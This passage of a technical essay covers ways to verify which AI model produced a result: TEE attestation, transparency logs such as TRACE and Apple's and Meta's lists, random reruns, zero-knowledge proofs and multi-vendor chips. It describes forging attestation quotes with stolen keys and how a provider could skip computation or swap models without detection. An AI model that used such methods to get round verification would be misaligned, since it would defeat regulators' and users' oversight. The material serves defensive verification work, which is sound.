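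Those are harder to replace, because the makers burn the underlying secrets into fuses. How hard depends on the design. Intel and AMD derive their chips' signing keys from a fused secret, so in principle a firmware update could derive a new type of key from the same secret, and the maker could certify it. On NVIDIA's H100, according to the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues, the fused key itself signs the certificate for the attestation key. An update can't change a fused key, so the owner might have to replace the GPU. Chips also check firmware updates against the maker's public key. If that check uses an old algorithm, an attacker with a quantum computer could sign malicious firmware and bypass the new protections.

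An anchor can preserve quotes from before that day, because hash functions resist quantum attacks much better. The best known general quantum method would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. A forger could produce a new quote for 3 March 2026 but could not make it match the old hash on the ledger.

This works only if the evidence for the date also remains trustworthy. A time-stamping authority's stamp and a proof that Hedera's nodes signed a block both depend on signatures. If those signatures use vulnerable algorithms, the supplier must restamp the records before the algorithms are broken. Bitcoin uses vulnerable signatures to control who can spend its coins, but the order of its blocks depends on hashes and computing work. For a hospital that keeps scans for 30 years, this may be a better reason to use a public ledger than any of the flaws found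 in 2025.

### TRACE and the transparency log

Verifiable Compute is one company's product and uses one ledger. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format that any company can adopt for the same kind of record. OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and introduced it in June 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the Linux Foundation announced in August that it would govern the specification.

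PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* (2026) includes a sample record for an AI agent that processes payments. The agent uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and runs on an AMD server with SEV-SNP. The record contains:

- a hash of the model's weights
- the TEE's measurement
- a hash of the policy that the agent had to follow
- a hash of its three calls to outside tools
- a verifier's verdict
- the time of issue
- a link to an entry in a transparency log

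The sample also shows some limits of the format. If the agent contacts Claude over the internet, as it usually does, the program in the TEE has no access to the weights and has to copy their hash from somebody else. The record includes the measurement and the verdict but not the chip's signed quote, so a regulator could repeat the verifier's check only if someone had kept the quote separately.

The dates in the sample don't match, either. The time of issue, given as a count of seconds, works out to 23 June 2025, but the link to the log contains the date 23 June 2026. This is surely a slip in an invented example, but a signature can't reveal this kind of error, because the signer would have signed the wrong date along with everything else. A log that recorded the time of arrival would expose it.

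TRACE's log uses an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). A company signs a statement about a product, such as a piece of software, and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt proving that the log contains the statement. IETF's *SCITT Architecture* (2025) compares this to notarisation. Like a notary, the service can confirm who signed a statement without verifying that it is true.

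SCITT does not require any particular clock. Fassbender points out that the service records the time of registration, so the same operator manages both the evidence and its timeline. Outsiders can check that the log has only grown, which establishes the order of entries but not when they were registered. Fassbender proposes also sending a hash of each signed statement to Bitcoin, so that the date comes from outside the service, usually after a few hours' delay.

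Fassbender's company runs two such anchoring services and would benefit if others adopted the idea. The proposal discloses the services' shortcomings. It recommends calling a record anchored only once at least six blocks, counting the one with the hash, are in place, but neither service checks this yet. Their verification tool also takes its Bitcoin data from a single website, so its results count as "unverifiable" under the proposal's own rules. Someone else has built an implementation that does check for the six blocks.

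The TRACE project keeps a public registry of records in a hash tree. Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE, a hardware-backed runtime evidence specification* quotes OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, who leads the project, as saying that such evidence must be "not controlled by the vendor producing it". By that standard, a company that uses TRACE needs a log with an independent operator or independent witnesses. The Linux Foundation governs the format, but that doesn't provide either.

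TRACE also inherits the chips' weaknesses. Channel Insider's *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* notes that TRACE does not protect a TEE against side channels or prove that a model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. If someone used TEE.fail to forge the quote, an honest verifier could approve it, and the record would contain a favourable verdict and a valid receipt.

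It is too early to judge how widely companies will use the format. Version 0.1 was a preview for developers and was likely to change. Its software library had about 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated systems often download the same library many times. OPAQUE announced that an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, would host the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation had removed every mention of the group from their statements.

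### Would a simpler receipt do?

Hedera argues that administrators can alter the logs in a central database, and that such systems cannot credibly provide the audit trails required by the EU AI Act. This is a fair objection to a database that the supplier runs alone, but a much weaker one when someone independent of the supplier keeps the record of the date.

The hospital's supplier could simply send the regulator one hash every evening. If the regulator received the hash on 3 March and kept it safely, it would not need to trust anyone else about the date. It would not see any patient's data, and the hashes from one supplier would take up less than 12 kilobytes a year. The T, C and D analysis would give the same results, because it requires a reliable *T*, not a distributed ledger.

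The regulator's receipt is less convincing to other people, because they would have to trust the regulator's files. A patient might accuse the regulator of protecting the supplier, or a regulator in another country might want to use the same records. The supplier could satisfy many of them by also getting a stamp from a commercial time-stamping authority. Fassbender acknowledges that such a stamp can also have a legal advantage, since some jurisdictions presume that a qualified timestamp is accurate but give a Bitcoin anchor no such status. In a lawsuit, that presumption might matter more than the strength of the cryptography.

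If an authority's key were stolen, none of its stamps could be trusted, which is a reason to get a second stamp elsewhere. If the authority closes in an orderly way, its old stamps remain valid, but somebody has to preserve the certificates needed to check them.

A log with independent witnesses is another alternative to a distributed ledger. An IETF draft from August 2026 proposes such a log for the records of AI agents, modelled on the public logs of website certificates.

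A distributed ledger is most useful when the parties have no authority in common, when they distrust the authority, or when the records may outlast the institutions that timestamped them. It is also cheap enough for a supplier to add to the other methods. But a better ledger only makes *T* more certain. TEE.fail and Fabricked make the regulator doubt *C*, and more timestamps do not reduce that doubt. For the reading of 3 March, the regulator's own receipt and a timestamp from an established authority would provide nearly all the protection that Verifiable Compute gets from Hedera.

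## What if the ledger also lists approved software or checks the attestation?

In the arrangements described so far, the ledger dates a record, and someone else, who may be the supplier in the hospital's case, decides whether the measurement in a quote belongs to acceptable software. Some companies now publish every approved measurement on a log, and their users' phones send data only to servers whose measurement is listed there. Developers have also written programs that run on a blockchain and check quotes. A blockchain, such as Ethereum, is a ledger maintained jointly by many independent computers.

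### A list that the phone checks

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design in which the company publishes the measurement of every release of its server software on an append-only log. The phone encrypts each request so that a server can decrypt it only if the server has a valid certificate and its attested measurement matches a release on the log.

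Listing approved software in a public ledger protects users against software altered to target one person. Suppose a government orders Apple to copy one user's requests. Without the list, Apple could direct that user to a server running altered software, and nobody else would notice. With the list, the phone won't send requests to that server unless Apple publishes the altered software's measurement where any researcher can see it. Apple also hides users' identities from the system that assigns requests to servers, which makes it hard to direct one person's requests to a chosen machine.

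The list does not prevent Apple from sending a harmful release to everyone. Apple promised to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, or sooner if an update came out. A harmful version could run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it, though they could see its measurement in the log from the start. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac.

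In the original design, Apple made the chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres. The security firm Trail of Bits (2024) objected in *PCC* that attestation gives users only limited guarantees when Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Like any chip maker, Apple could certify a fake server, which could then report any measurement on the list. To guard against hardware tampering, Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data centre.

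In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for any component that could leak users' data must now rely on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key alone would not be enough to impersonate such a component. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, so a thief would need a key from one of those machines, not one from a chip bought elsewhere. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

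This change moves part of the root of trust away from Apple by adding chip makers as trusted parties. Apple alone still decides which software its phones accept. Outsiders can inspect more of that software than they could on an ordinary cloud server, because Apple and Google built an open-source version of the layer beneath the protected virtual machines, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) report in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*.

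### WhatsApp and Cloudflare

Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies, using servers with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Meta sends Cloudflare the hash of each approved component. Cloudflare numbers, dates and signs the entry, then returns the signature, which the server later presents with its quote. The WhatsApp app contains AMD's root key and the key for Cloudflare's log, and it connects only if both sets of signatures are valid.

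Approval also has to expire, or a server could keep using an old version with a known flaw. Entries for the basic server software expire after weeks, and entries for models after months. For urgent cases, Meta publishes a revocation list every three hours. Cloudflare's signature on that list expires after 24 hours, so a server cannot keep presenting an old copy that omits the latest revocations.

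| Service | Whose chips identify the server | Who approves the software | What researchers can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute, 2024 | Apple's | Apple | All software images and some source code |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Intel's, NVIDIA's and Google's | Apple | All software images and the open-source layer beneath them |
| Private Processing | AMD's and NVIDIA's | Meta | Software, revocation lists and the list of authorised machines, but not models or system prompts |

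Because Meta keeps its models private, researchers can see that a model's hash has changed but not how the new model behaves. The hospital's regulator could accept that limit if the clearance file included the hash of version 4.2, because it could then recognise the model without seeing the weights.

Cloudflare's log is a plain list, not a hash tree. The phone therefore relies on Cloudflare's signature and cannot verify that the entry is in the same log that auditors read. If Meta and Cloudflare colluded, Cloudflare could sign a special version and leave it out of the public record. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a summary of the firm's 12-week review, lists this reliance on one honest party but rates it informational. The rating is reasonable if the main worry is Meta acting alone.

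A WhatsApp user can also collect evidence against both companies. The app can produce a report with the quote, AMD's certificates, and Cloudflare's signature, date and entry number. If auditors could not find that entry in Cloudflare's log, the signature would show that Cloudflare had approved something in secret. Few people will ever check, but a secret version would be risky to use if even a few might. The hospital could likewise save such a report with each reading, so it would not have to depend on the supplier's files.

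AMD remains a root of trust throughout. Meta's white paper says that defeating the attestation would take collusion with Meta's hardware vendors, and treats such collusion as out of scope. Users also depend on Meta for the app, since Meta writes it and chooses the keys inside it.

### Gaps between the list and the server

A list of measurements is useful only if the measurement covers everything that matters. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Private Processing before its launch, eight of them severe. In one, the server loaded some settings after the chip took the measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that a Meta insider could have used one of those settings to load malicious code, and the phone would still have received a valid quote with an approved measurement.

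The measurement also left out the tables that the hypervisor gives each virtual machine to describe the available hardware. A malicious hypervisor could have gained access to protected memory by listing a fake device in these tables.

Two more of the severe findings concerned the list itself. Meta divides its log into sections so that approval for one kind of component can't be used for another, but the system did not enforce the division. It also did not check that a quote came from one of Meta's own machines, so it would accept a key from any genuine AMD chip. Meta has since added the identities of its authorised machines to the log.

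Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed, giving its reasons. The problems were mistakes in Meta's system, not flaws in the idea of a public list, but Trail of Bits expects other TEE services to make the same mistakes.

One severe problem, the lack of a fully reproducible build, has been harder to solve. An outsider can match a hash on the log to readable source code only if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same code gets exactly the same file. Otherwise, a researcher has to work out what the program does from its machine code, which takes far longer. In April 2026, Trail of Bits wrote that Meta had made progress but that full reproducibility was still difficult.

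### Services with a private list

On an ordinary cloud service, the company may keep the approved measurements to itself. *Transparency has value*, an essay on cloud firmware, describes how a cloud company can restart a customer's virtual machine with new firmware and update its own verification service to accept it, without announcing either step. A customer who relies on that service sees the check pass both before and after the change. The new firmware may well be an urgent repair, as it was in 2023 for a flaw called BlackLotus, but the customer has no way to tell. The essay recommends that cloud companies publish the source code and measurement well before each rollout.

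The hospital's supplier could do the same thing with its model. If it rolled out version 4.3 a week early and added the new hash to a private list, every attestation would pass. On a public list, the entry for 4.3 would have a date, which the regulator could compare with the date of clearance. The regulator could also write the list itself. The hospital's software would then refuse to send scans to version 4.3 until the regulator had added it.

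In that case, the list would move a root of trust from the supplier to the regulator, who would decide which model is acceptable. The chip maker would still vouch for which model was running.

An outside audit is another substitute for a public list. When Google launched Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models for phone users, it relied on an external auditor's approval of the design and said it would later add more ways for outsiders to verify the system. The security firm NCC Group (2025) spent 21 person-days on the architecture and another 64 on selected components. Auditors with that much time can find faults that a list of hashes would not reveal. But their report covers only the version they examined, so a user months later needs other evidence that the servers still run that version.

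### Microsoft's Code Transparency Service

In both phone services, a company lists its own software and outsiders inspect it afterwards. In 2023, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues at Microsoft proposed that the ledger also apply rules before accepting an entry. Their Code Transparency Service follows the same SCITT procedure as TRACE's log. The supplier registers a signed claim endorsing the hash of a new version and gets a receipt. The cloud company then loads that version into a TEE, which attests to it. The user's software checks the TEE's quote, the claim and the receipt before sending any data.

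The registration policy can require that an authorised manager signed the release or that a trusted build service compiled it. It can also require the supplier to store copies of the code outside its control, so that auditors can find them later. For the hospital, a policy could require a signed claim from the regulator before the service registers any new version of the model.

The service can also issue a receipt showing that, as of yesterday, no newer version had replaced this one. That prevents a cloud company from quietly running an old release with a known flaw. Users do not have to wait for anyone to review an urgent repair. If the repair turns out to contain a back door, the ledger shows who signed it.

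The researchers' prototype could register 1,550 claims per second. It ran on several machines that had to agree on each entry. Each machine ran it inside an Intel SGX enclave, so users could ask for an attestation of the ledger itself. A group of members voted on changes to the ledger's rules.

Like the log that Sachde proposed, a ledger that runs in TEEs depends on trust in the chip maker, and WireTap extracted the keys that sign SGX quotes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap researchers used a forged quote to pass their machine off as genuine on the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers use SGX. The network then sent the machine the consensus seed, a secret that its TEEs share. Microsoft's service has a different design, and the same attack might not work on it, but it also relies on an Intel quote to establish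 whether a machine is genuine.

Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised service could issue receipts for software it never registered. Anyone with a copy of the ledger could replay it and show that the receipt was false, but by then users' software might already have accepted the receipt and sent its data. If the hospital's readings and the list of approved models both depended on Intel's attestation, one method of forging quotes could defeat both protections. Keeping the list on other hardware, or on a log with outside witnesses, would avoid that.

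### Who reviews the listed software?

A published hash shows that a company has committed to a version, but not that anyone competent has reviewed it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (Kocaoğullar et al., 2024) defines three levels of openness according to who does the reviewing. Each level keeps the requirements of the one before.

| Level | Who reviews the code | What the company has to provide |
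|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its own staff | A signed endorsement of each release, on a log that an independent party keeps |
| 2 | Also outside experts whom it admits | Instructions for building the software, and normally a reproducible build |
| 3 | Also anyone who wants to | Public source code |

Level 1 already prevents the company from later denying that it issued a release, and it lets users confirm that they have the same version as everyone else. However, an attacker could still delay news of an update to certain users, keeping them on a flawed version that the ledger lists.

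At level 2, outside reviewers compile the code themselves and compare the hash of the result with the one on the log. This takes time, which is a problem when a company needs to release a security fix within hours. Kocaoğullar and colleagues suggest that the company could release the fix at once with a signed promise of an outside review by a given date. Level 3 attracts more reviewers but doesn't guarantee that they will find the flaws. The researchers cite the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used open-source encryption software.

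None of the levels covers the chip. The researchers found no practical way to confirm at scale that a finished chip matches its published design, though reproducible builds allow the equivalent check for software. The framework's security therefore depends on the hardware being correct.

They also tested whether these levels make people more willing to share data. Between August and November 2024, they recruited 817 non-experts through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and analysed 758 responses. Participants watched a video about TEEs and saw six imaginary virtual-assistant apps. Each app needed a different kind of data, such as medical or financial records, and the researchers randomly assigned it one of the three levels or no review. Participants then rated how comfortable they would be with each app.

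About half of the participants saw a brief explanation. They were least comfortable with no review, most comfortable with level 2, and about equally comfortable with levels 1 and 3. The others saw a video that was about a minute longer and answered more questions about it. In this group, comfort rose with every level, and three-quarters preferred level 3 to level 2. The share of participants who falsely believed that reviewers could see or alter users' data was 18% after the brief explanation and 6% after the longer one.

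The extra minute may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also reworded their description of level 2. The study also measured how comfortable people felt about hypothetical apps, not whether they could tell good evidence from bad. Some participants who got the brief explanation liked level 2 because they assumed that only outside reviewers were experts, although the researchers had described all the reviewers as experts. A hospital could just as easily read too much into the words "publicly listed".

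### A blockchain program as the verifier

Some blockchains can run programs as well as store records. Every computer that checks the blockchain runs the program on the same input and has to get the same result. The company Automata offers such a program that checks Intel quotes. Unlike an ordinary verifier, it cannot look anything up on Intel's website, so somebody has to upload Intel's certificates and revocation lists to the blockchain and keep them current.

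Checking an attestation on Ethereum costs far more than anchoring a hash. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and checking one Intel quote reportedly takes about 4 to 5 million gas, roughly 200 times as much as a simple payment. The price of gas varies, but at a billionth of an ether (Ethereum's currency) per unit, each check costs $4 to $5 for every $1,000 that an ether is worth. With ether at $1,000, if the hospital's supplier produced a separate quote for each of 212 readings in a day, checking them all would cost about $850 to $1,060. Anchoring all 212 readings on Hedera with a single hash costs a small fraction of a cent.

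Attestations from the big cloud companies differ in how well they suit this method. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a blockchain program can check Intel quotes from Google Cloud directly, but when the article appeared, those quotes didn't show that the chip was in a Google building. AWS Nitro attestations have a single chain of signatures ending at AWS, so one check covers both the software and the company running the machine. Microsoft's Azure adds its own layers of evidence to Intel's, which makes a direct check impractical. A TEE on another cloud would have to check the Azure evidence first, and the blockchain program would then check that TEE.

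TEE.fail reports that Automata's program, running on a test network, accepted a quote forged with the paper's attack. The program worked correctly, since a genuine Intel key had signed the quote.

More computers would not have helped, because the computers on a blockchain all apply the same rule to the same file. If one accepts a forged quote, they all do. So if a single verifier has a probability *p* of accepting the forgery, the chance that all *N* accept it is also *p*. If their mistakes were independent, the chance would be *pᴺ*, or one in a million for three verifiers with *p* at 1%. Repeating the check protects only against a computer that misreports the result.

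Each Hedera node contributes a reading from its own clock to a timestamp, so the honest nodes can outvote a false reading. But the computers that check a quote have not observed the server that produced it, so to catch a forgery they would need evidence from another source, such as the second vendor that Apple requires for its most sensitive components.

The blockchain does replace the company that would otherwise run the verifier. Anyone can read the program's rules and see which quotes it accepted and when. This is most useful if the relying party is also a program on the blockchain, such as one that automatically pays the supplier for each reading with a valid quote. The hospital's regulator can run an ordinary verifier on its own computer at almost no cost. With the same rules and revocation list, that verifier will give the same answer, including for a forged quote.

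## Can a computation be verified without trusting the chip maker?

A public ledger cannot verify a computation alone, because it permanently records only what the supplier claimed and when. A chip's signature can be used to check the claim, but an ordinary verifier also accepts an attestation quote forged with a stolen key. The alternatives are to rerun the computation on other hardware, demand a mathematical proof of the result, or require chips from different makers to agree.

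### Rerunning a random sample

Suppose the hospital's supplier anchors a record of every reading. At the end of the year, the regulator picks some records at random and asks for the files behind them. It reruns version 4.2 on each scan, on a computer the supplier doesn't control, and compares the results. The supplier must anchor the records before it can know which ones the regulator will pick. Otherwise it could use the approved model for those and a cheaper one for the rest.

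If a fraction *f* of the records is false, a randomly chosen record is honest with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *k* random picks include at least one false record is therefore

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calculates some values:

| Records rerun | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
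|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about 3/*f* reruns. This number doesn't depend on the total number of records, so if *f* is 1%, 300 reruns work as well for a supplier with 77 million readings a year as for one with 77,000 (about 212 a day).

Sampling is good at detecting widespread cheating but is unlikely to find a single false reading. If only one of the 77,000 readings were false, 300 reruns would have about a 0.4% chance of finding it. When a particular reading is in dispute, the regulator should rerun it.

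The formula also assumes the false records are in the pool, so someone still has to compare the pool with the hospital's own list of scans.

Many models choose their outputs partly at random, so a rerun reproduces the output only if the record includes the seed, the number from which the software derives its random choices. The supplier should not pick the seed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system in which the server derives the seed from a nonce that the client sends. Once the scan, the model and the seed are fixed, version 4.2 has only one correct reading, so the supplier gains nothing by running the scan three times and filing the most favourable result, a form of cheating that signatures could not expose.

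### When two honest chips disagree

A rerun on different hardware can give a slightly different answer even if nobody cheated. Chips round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps affects the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If the chip adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests it handles together. Solberg notes that in a language model, one changed word alters everything that follows.

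The regulator could accept small differences. TOPLOC, for example, allows for rounding when it compares fingerprints of the model's intermediate values. But Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out that a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding also allows shortcuts whose effects are equally small. On inputs of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, Song found that a provider that knew exactly what to skip could avoid 34% to 55% of the computation without detectably changing the outputs.

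Cankaya would remove the differences instead. The record would have to state the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the supplier has to log little more than one extra number per step. Software on another maker's hardware can then reproduce the original chip's rounding exactly. Cankaya has demonstrated this with a 4-billion-parameter model, using an emulator not yet optimised for speed.

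Even the computer that reruns the computation does not have to be trustworthy. Cankaya suggests having a small, simple device hold the supplier's claimed output and pass only the inputs to a powerful AI chip. A tampered chip then cannot copy the claimed output, and can match it only by doing the computation.

The weights may be the harder problem, because the regulator can't rerun a model that the supplier refuses to hand over. Alternatively, several providers could run the same model and settle any disagreement by rerunning the disputed part. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), this needs only one honest provider. But only the hospital's supplier has version 4.2, so no other provider could run it.

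### Proving a result without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets the supplier keep its weights secret. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then expresses the model's computation as a huge set of equations and proves that it has values for every intermediate step that satisfy all the equations, while keeping those values hidden.

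Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck lets the regulator check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the supplier claims that 3, 1, 4 and 2 add up to 10. We can write the four terms as values of a function *g*, with *g*(0,0) = 3, *g*(0,1) = 1, *g*(1,0) = 4 and *g*(1,1) = 2, and extend *g* to other numbers along straight lines.

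1. The supplier sends *g*₁(*X*) = 4 + 2*X*, which gives the sum of the terms whose first label is *X*. The regulator checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = 4 + 6 = 10.
2. The regulator picks a random number, say 5, and works out *g*₁(5) = 14. The supplier must now show that *g*(5,0) + *g*(5,1) = 14.
3. The supplier sends *g*₂(*Y*) = 8 − 2*Y*, which stands for *g*(5,*Y*). The regulator checks that 8 + 6 = 14, picks another random number, say 3, and works out *g*₂(3) = 2.
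4. The regulator now has to check only one value, *g*(5,3) = 2, against the supplier's commitment.

A supplier that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines cross at no more than one point, so the regulator would miss the lie in that round only if its random number fell on that point. Sable picks these numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

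Sums don't cover every step of a model. For the other steps, the supplier proves that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance. In practice, the software generates the random numbers by hashing the supplier's earlier messages, so the regulator doesn't have to take part and anyone can check the finished proof years later.

For the hospital, the proof would establish that

*y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*),

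where F is the model's calculation, *W* the committed weights, *x* the scan, *r* the seed and *y* the reading. The clearance file would need to contain the commitment for version 4.2. The proof carries no date, so the regulator would still need an anchored hash of the reading, and it doesn't identify a machine. As Song puts it, the provider shows that it holds a valid record of the computation, whichever GPU did the work.

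Proofs can also cover a model's test results. Xia and colleagues list a system called zkLLMPoT, which proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. For a 13-billion-parameter model, one 512-token test input took 131 seconds, counting only the operations the system covers. The supplier could use such a proof to link version 4.2 to its audit without a TEE.

### What proofs cost in 2026

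An earlier system, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proving has since become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that another system, VerInf, had taken 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. At FlashProve's speed, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds.

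| | FlashProve | Sable | Attestable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion used per token) | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second | 53 tokens per second |
| Cost relative to ordinary computing | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times | Not published |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB | 135 MiB | 4 to 8 MiB |
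| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core | Under a second |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes, according to the company |

The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The two overhead ratios use different baselines, since Anthropic compared FlashProve with a widely used serving program and Solberg compared Sable with his own. Attestable, a start-up, announced its results in August. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable called them alpha results and did not name its proof system or release code that would let outsiders repeat them.

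The monetary cost of a proof is already modest. Solberg puts it at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. There is less data on image models. noze cites a preprint in which proving one result from a small image classifier took 2.2 seconds on a single processor core. The test images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so a hospital scan would take far longer.

The main difficulty is that these systems prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while ordinary services use floating-point numbers and round them. The two versions often choose different words. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token in a reply had a 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token reply would match at every token less than once in a thousand times. This fits Ticong's report, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model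 Is Actually Answering You*, that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token.

A supplier would therefore have to serve the whole-number version, and the regulator would have to approve it. The loss of quality may be acceptable. On two newer models, Sable's version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

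FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens and by default proves only one generated token per request, although Ticong reports that checking every token made no measurable difference to its speed. Sable proves the whole reply, including where it stops, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, a number the supplier would reach in three months at 212 readings a day.

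A proof replaces trust in a chip maker with trust in mathematics and in the software that checks the proof. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that FlashProve's protocol is sound. Help Net Security notes that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code are separate, and that the team doesn't promise they match. The regulator can reduce the risk of a mismatch by running both of the project's verifiers, one of which is written in Lean. The two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof.

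#### Proving only a sample

A supplier can avoid most of the computation needed for proofs by proving only some of its results. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. With zkLLM, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests daily. If every proof passed, an inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's answers were false. At FlashProve's speed, a single GPU could prove about 9,300 requests of 1,024 tokens a day, which gives almost the same assurance.

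Song's FlashProve-Next takes samples within a single answer, and works with the floating-point numbers that the server really used. The provider's software picks the samples by hashing its own commitment, so a cheat could prepare one commitment after another in private until the samples missed every false part. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the overall chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰. If half the computation is false, each sample misses the false half with probability ½, so *k* has to satisfy

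2⁶⁴ × (½)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰.

That takes at least 104 samples. Song uses 105 for each of three groups of checks, or 315 in total. It would need 2,073 to catch a provider who falsified a tenth of the work. At the default setting, a provider who skipped slightly less than half the computation could still pass. The system is also at an early stage. One proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds of GPU time, even with a looser security target and only 153 samples.

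When the regulator picks the samples itself, the supplier gets no second attempt, so a few hundred reruns are enough to detect a 1% rate.

### Requiring several makers' chips to agree

A supplier that will neither share its weights nor pay for proofs could still provide quotes from two makers' chips. If there is an independent 1% chance that the supplier can forge each quote, the chance that it can forge both is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand.

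Using an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU in one server doesn't remove the need to trust Intel, because someone who can forge the Intel quote doesn't need to defeat NVIDIA's attestation. To avoid relying on one chip maker, the supplier would have to run version 4.2 twice, for example on an Intel server and an AMD server, and present a quote from each for the same reading. This doubles the computing, and both runs must follow the same rounding rules or their results may differ by accident.

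The two risks are also unlikely to be independent. Intel and AMD left the same check out of their memory encryption, so a supplier that owns both servers can use the TEE.fail equipment on both. But Fabricked was a flaw in AMD's design, and a second quote from Intel would have exposed the forgery.

A small calculation shows how much a shared weakness matters. Suppose half of each chip's 1% risk comes from a weakness that both chips share, and half from weaknesses of its own. The chance that both fail is then about

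0.005 + 0.005² ≈ 0.5%.

The second chip has halved the risk instead of dividing it by a hundred. Cankaya therefore recommends devices that come from separate supply chains and share as little code and design as possible. The supplier's own program is also a shared weakness, because a bug in it could produce the same wrong reading on both servers.

With two machines, the regulator can see a disagreement but not which machine is wrong. A third machine can settle that, but the regulator then has to decide how many must agree. If each machine has an independent 1% risk of forgery, the chance of accepting a forged reading is one in a million if all three must agree, and about 0.03% if two are enough. However, the stricter rule allows one faulty machine to block a genuine reading. Aircraft and spacecraft also compare the outputs of several computers, but Cankaya notes that they typically do so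 to catch faults. Random faults are more likely to be independent than two attacks by the same person.

### Open hardware

If a chip maker published its designs, outsiders could look for flaws, but they would still not know what the factory had built. Cankaya cites research showing that someone could plant a back door by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. This leaves the circuit layout unchanged and is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

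Open designs are more promising for a small checking device than for a GPU. The TrustGuard prototype places such a device between an untrusted processor and the outside world, and the device releases an output only after checking the processor's steps. Its design is 3,543 lines of code, few enough that engineers could verify it mathematically.

### MIRI's design for rival states

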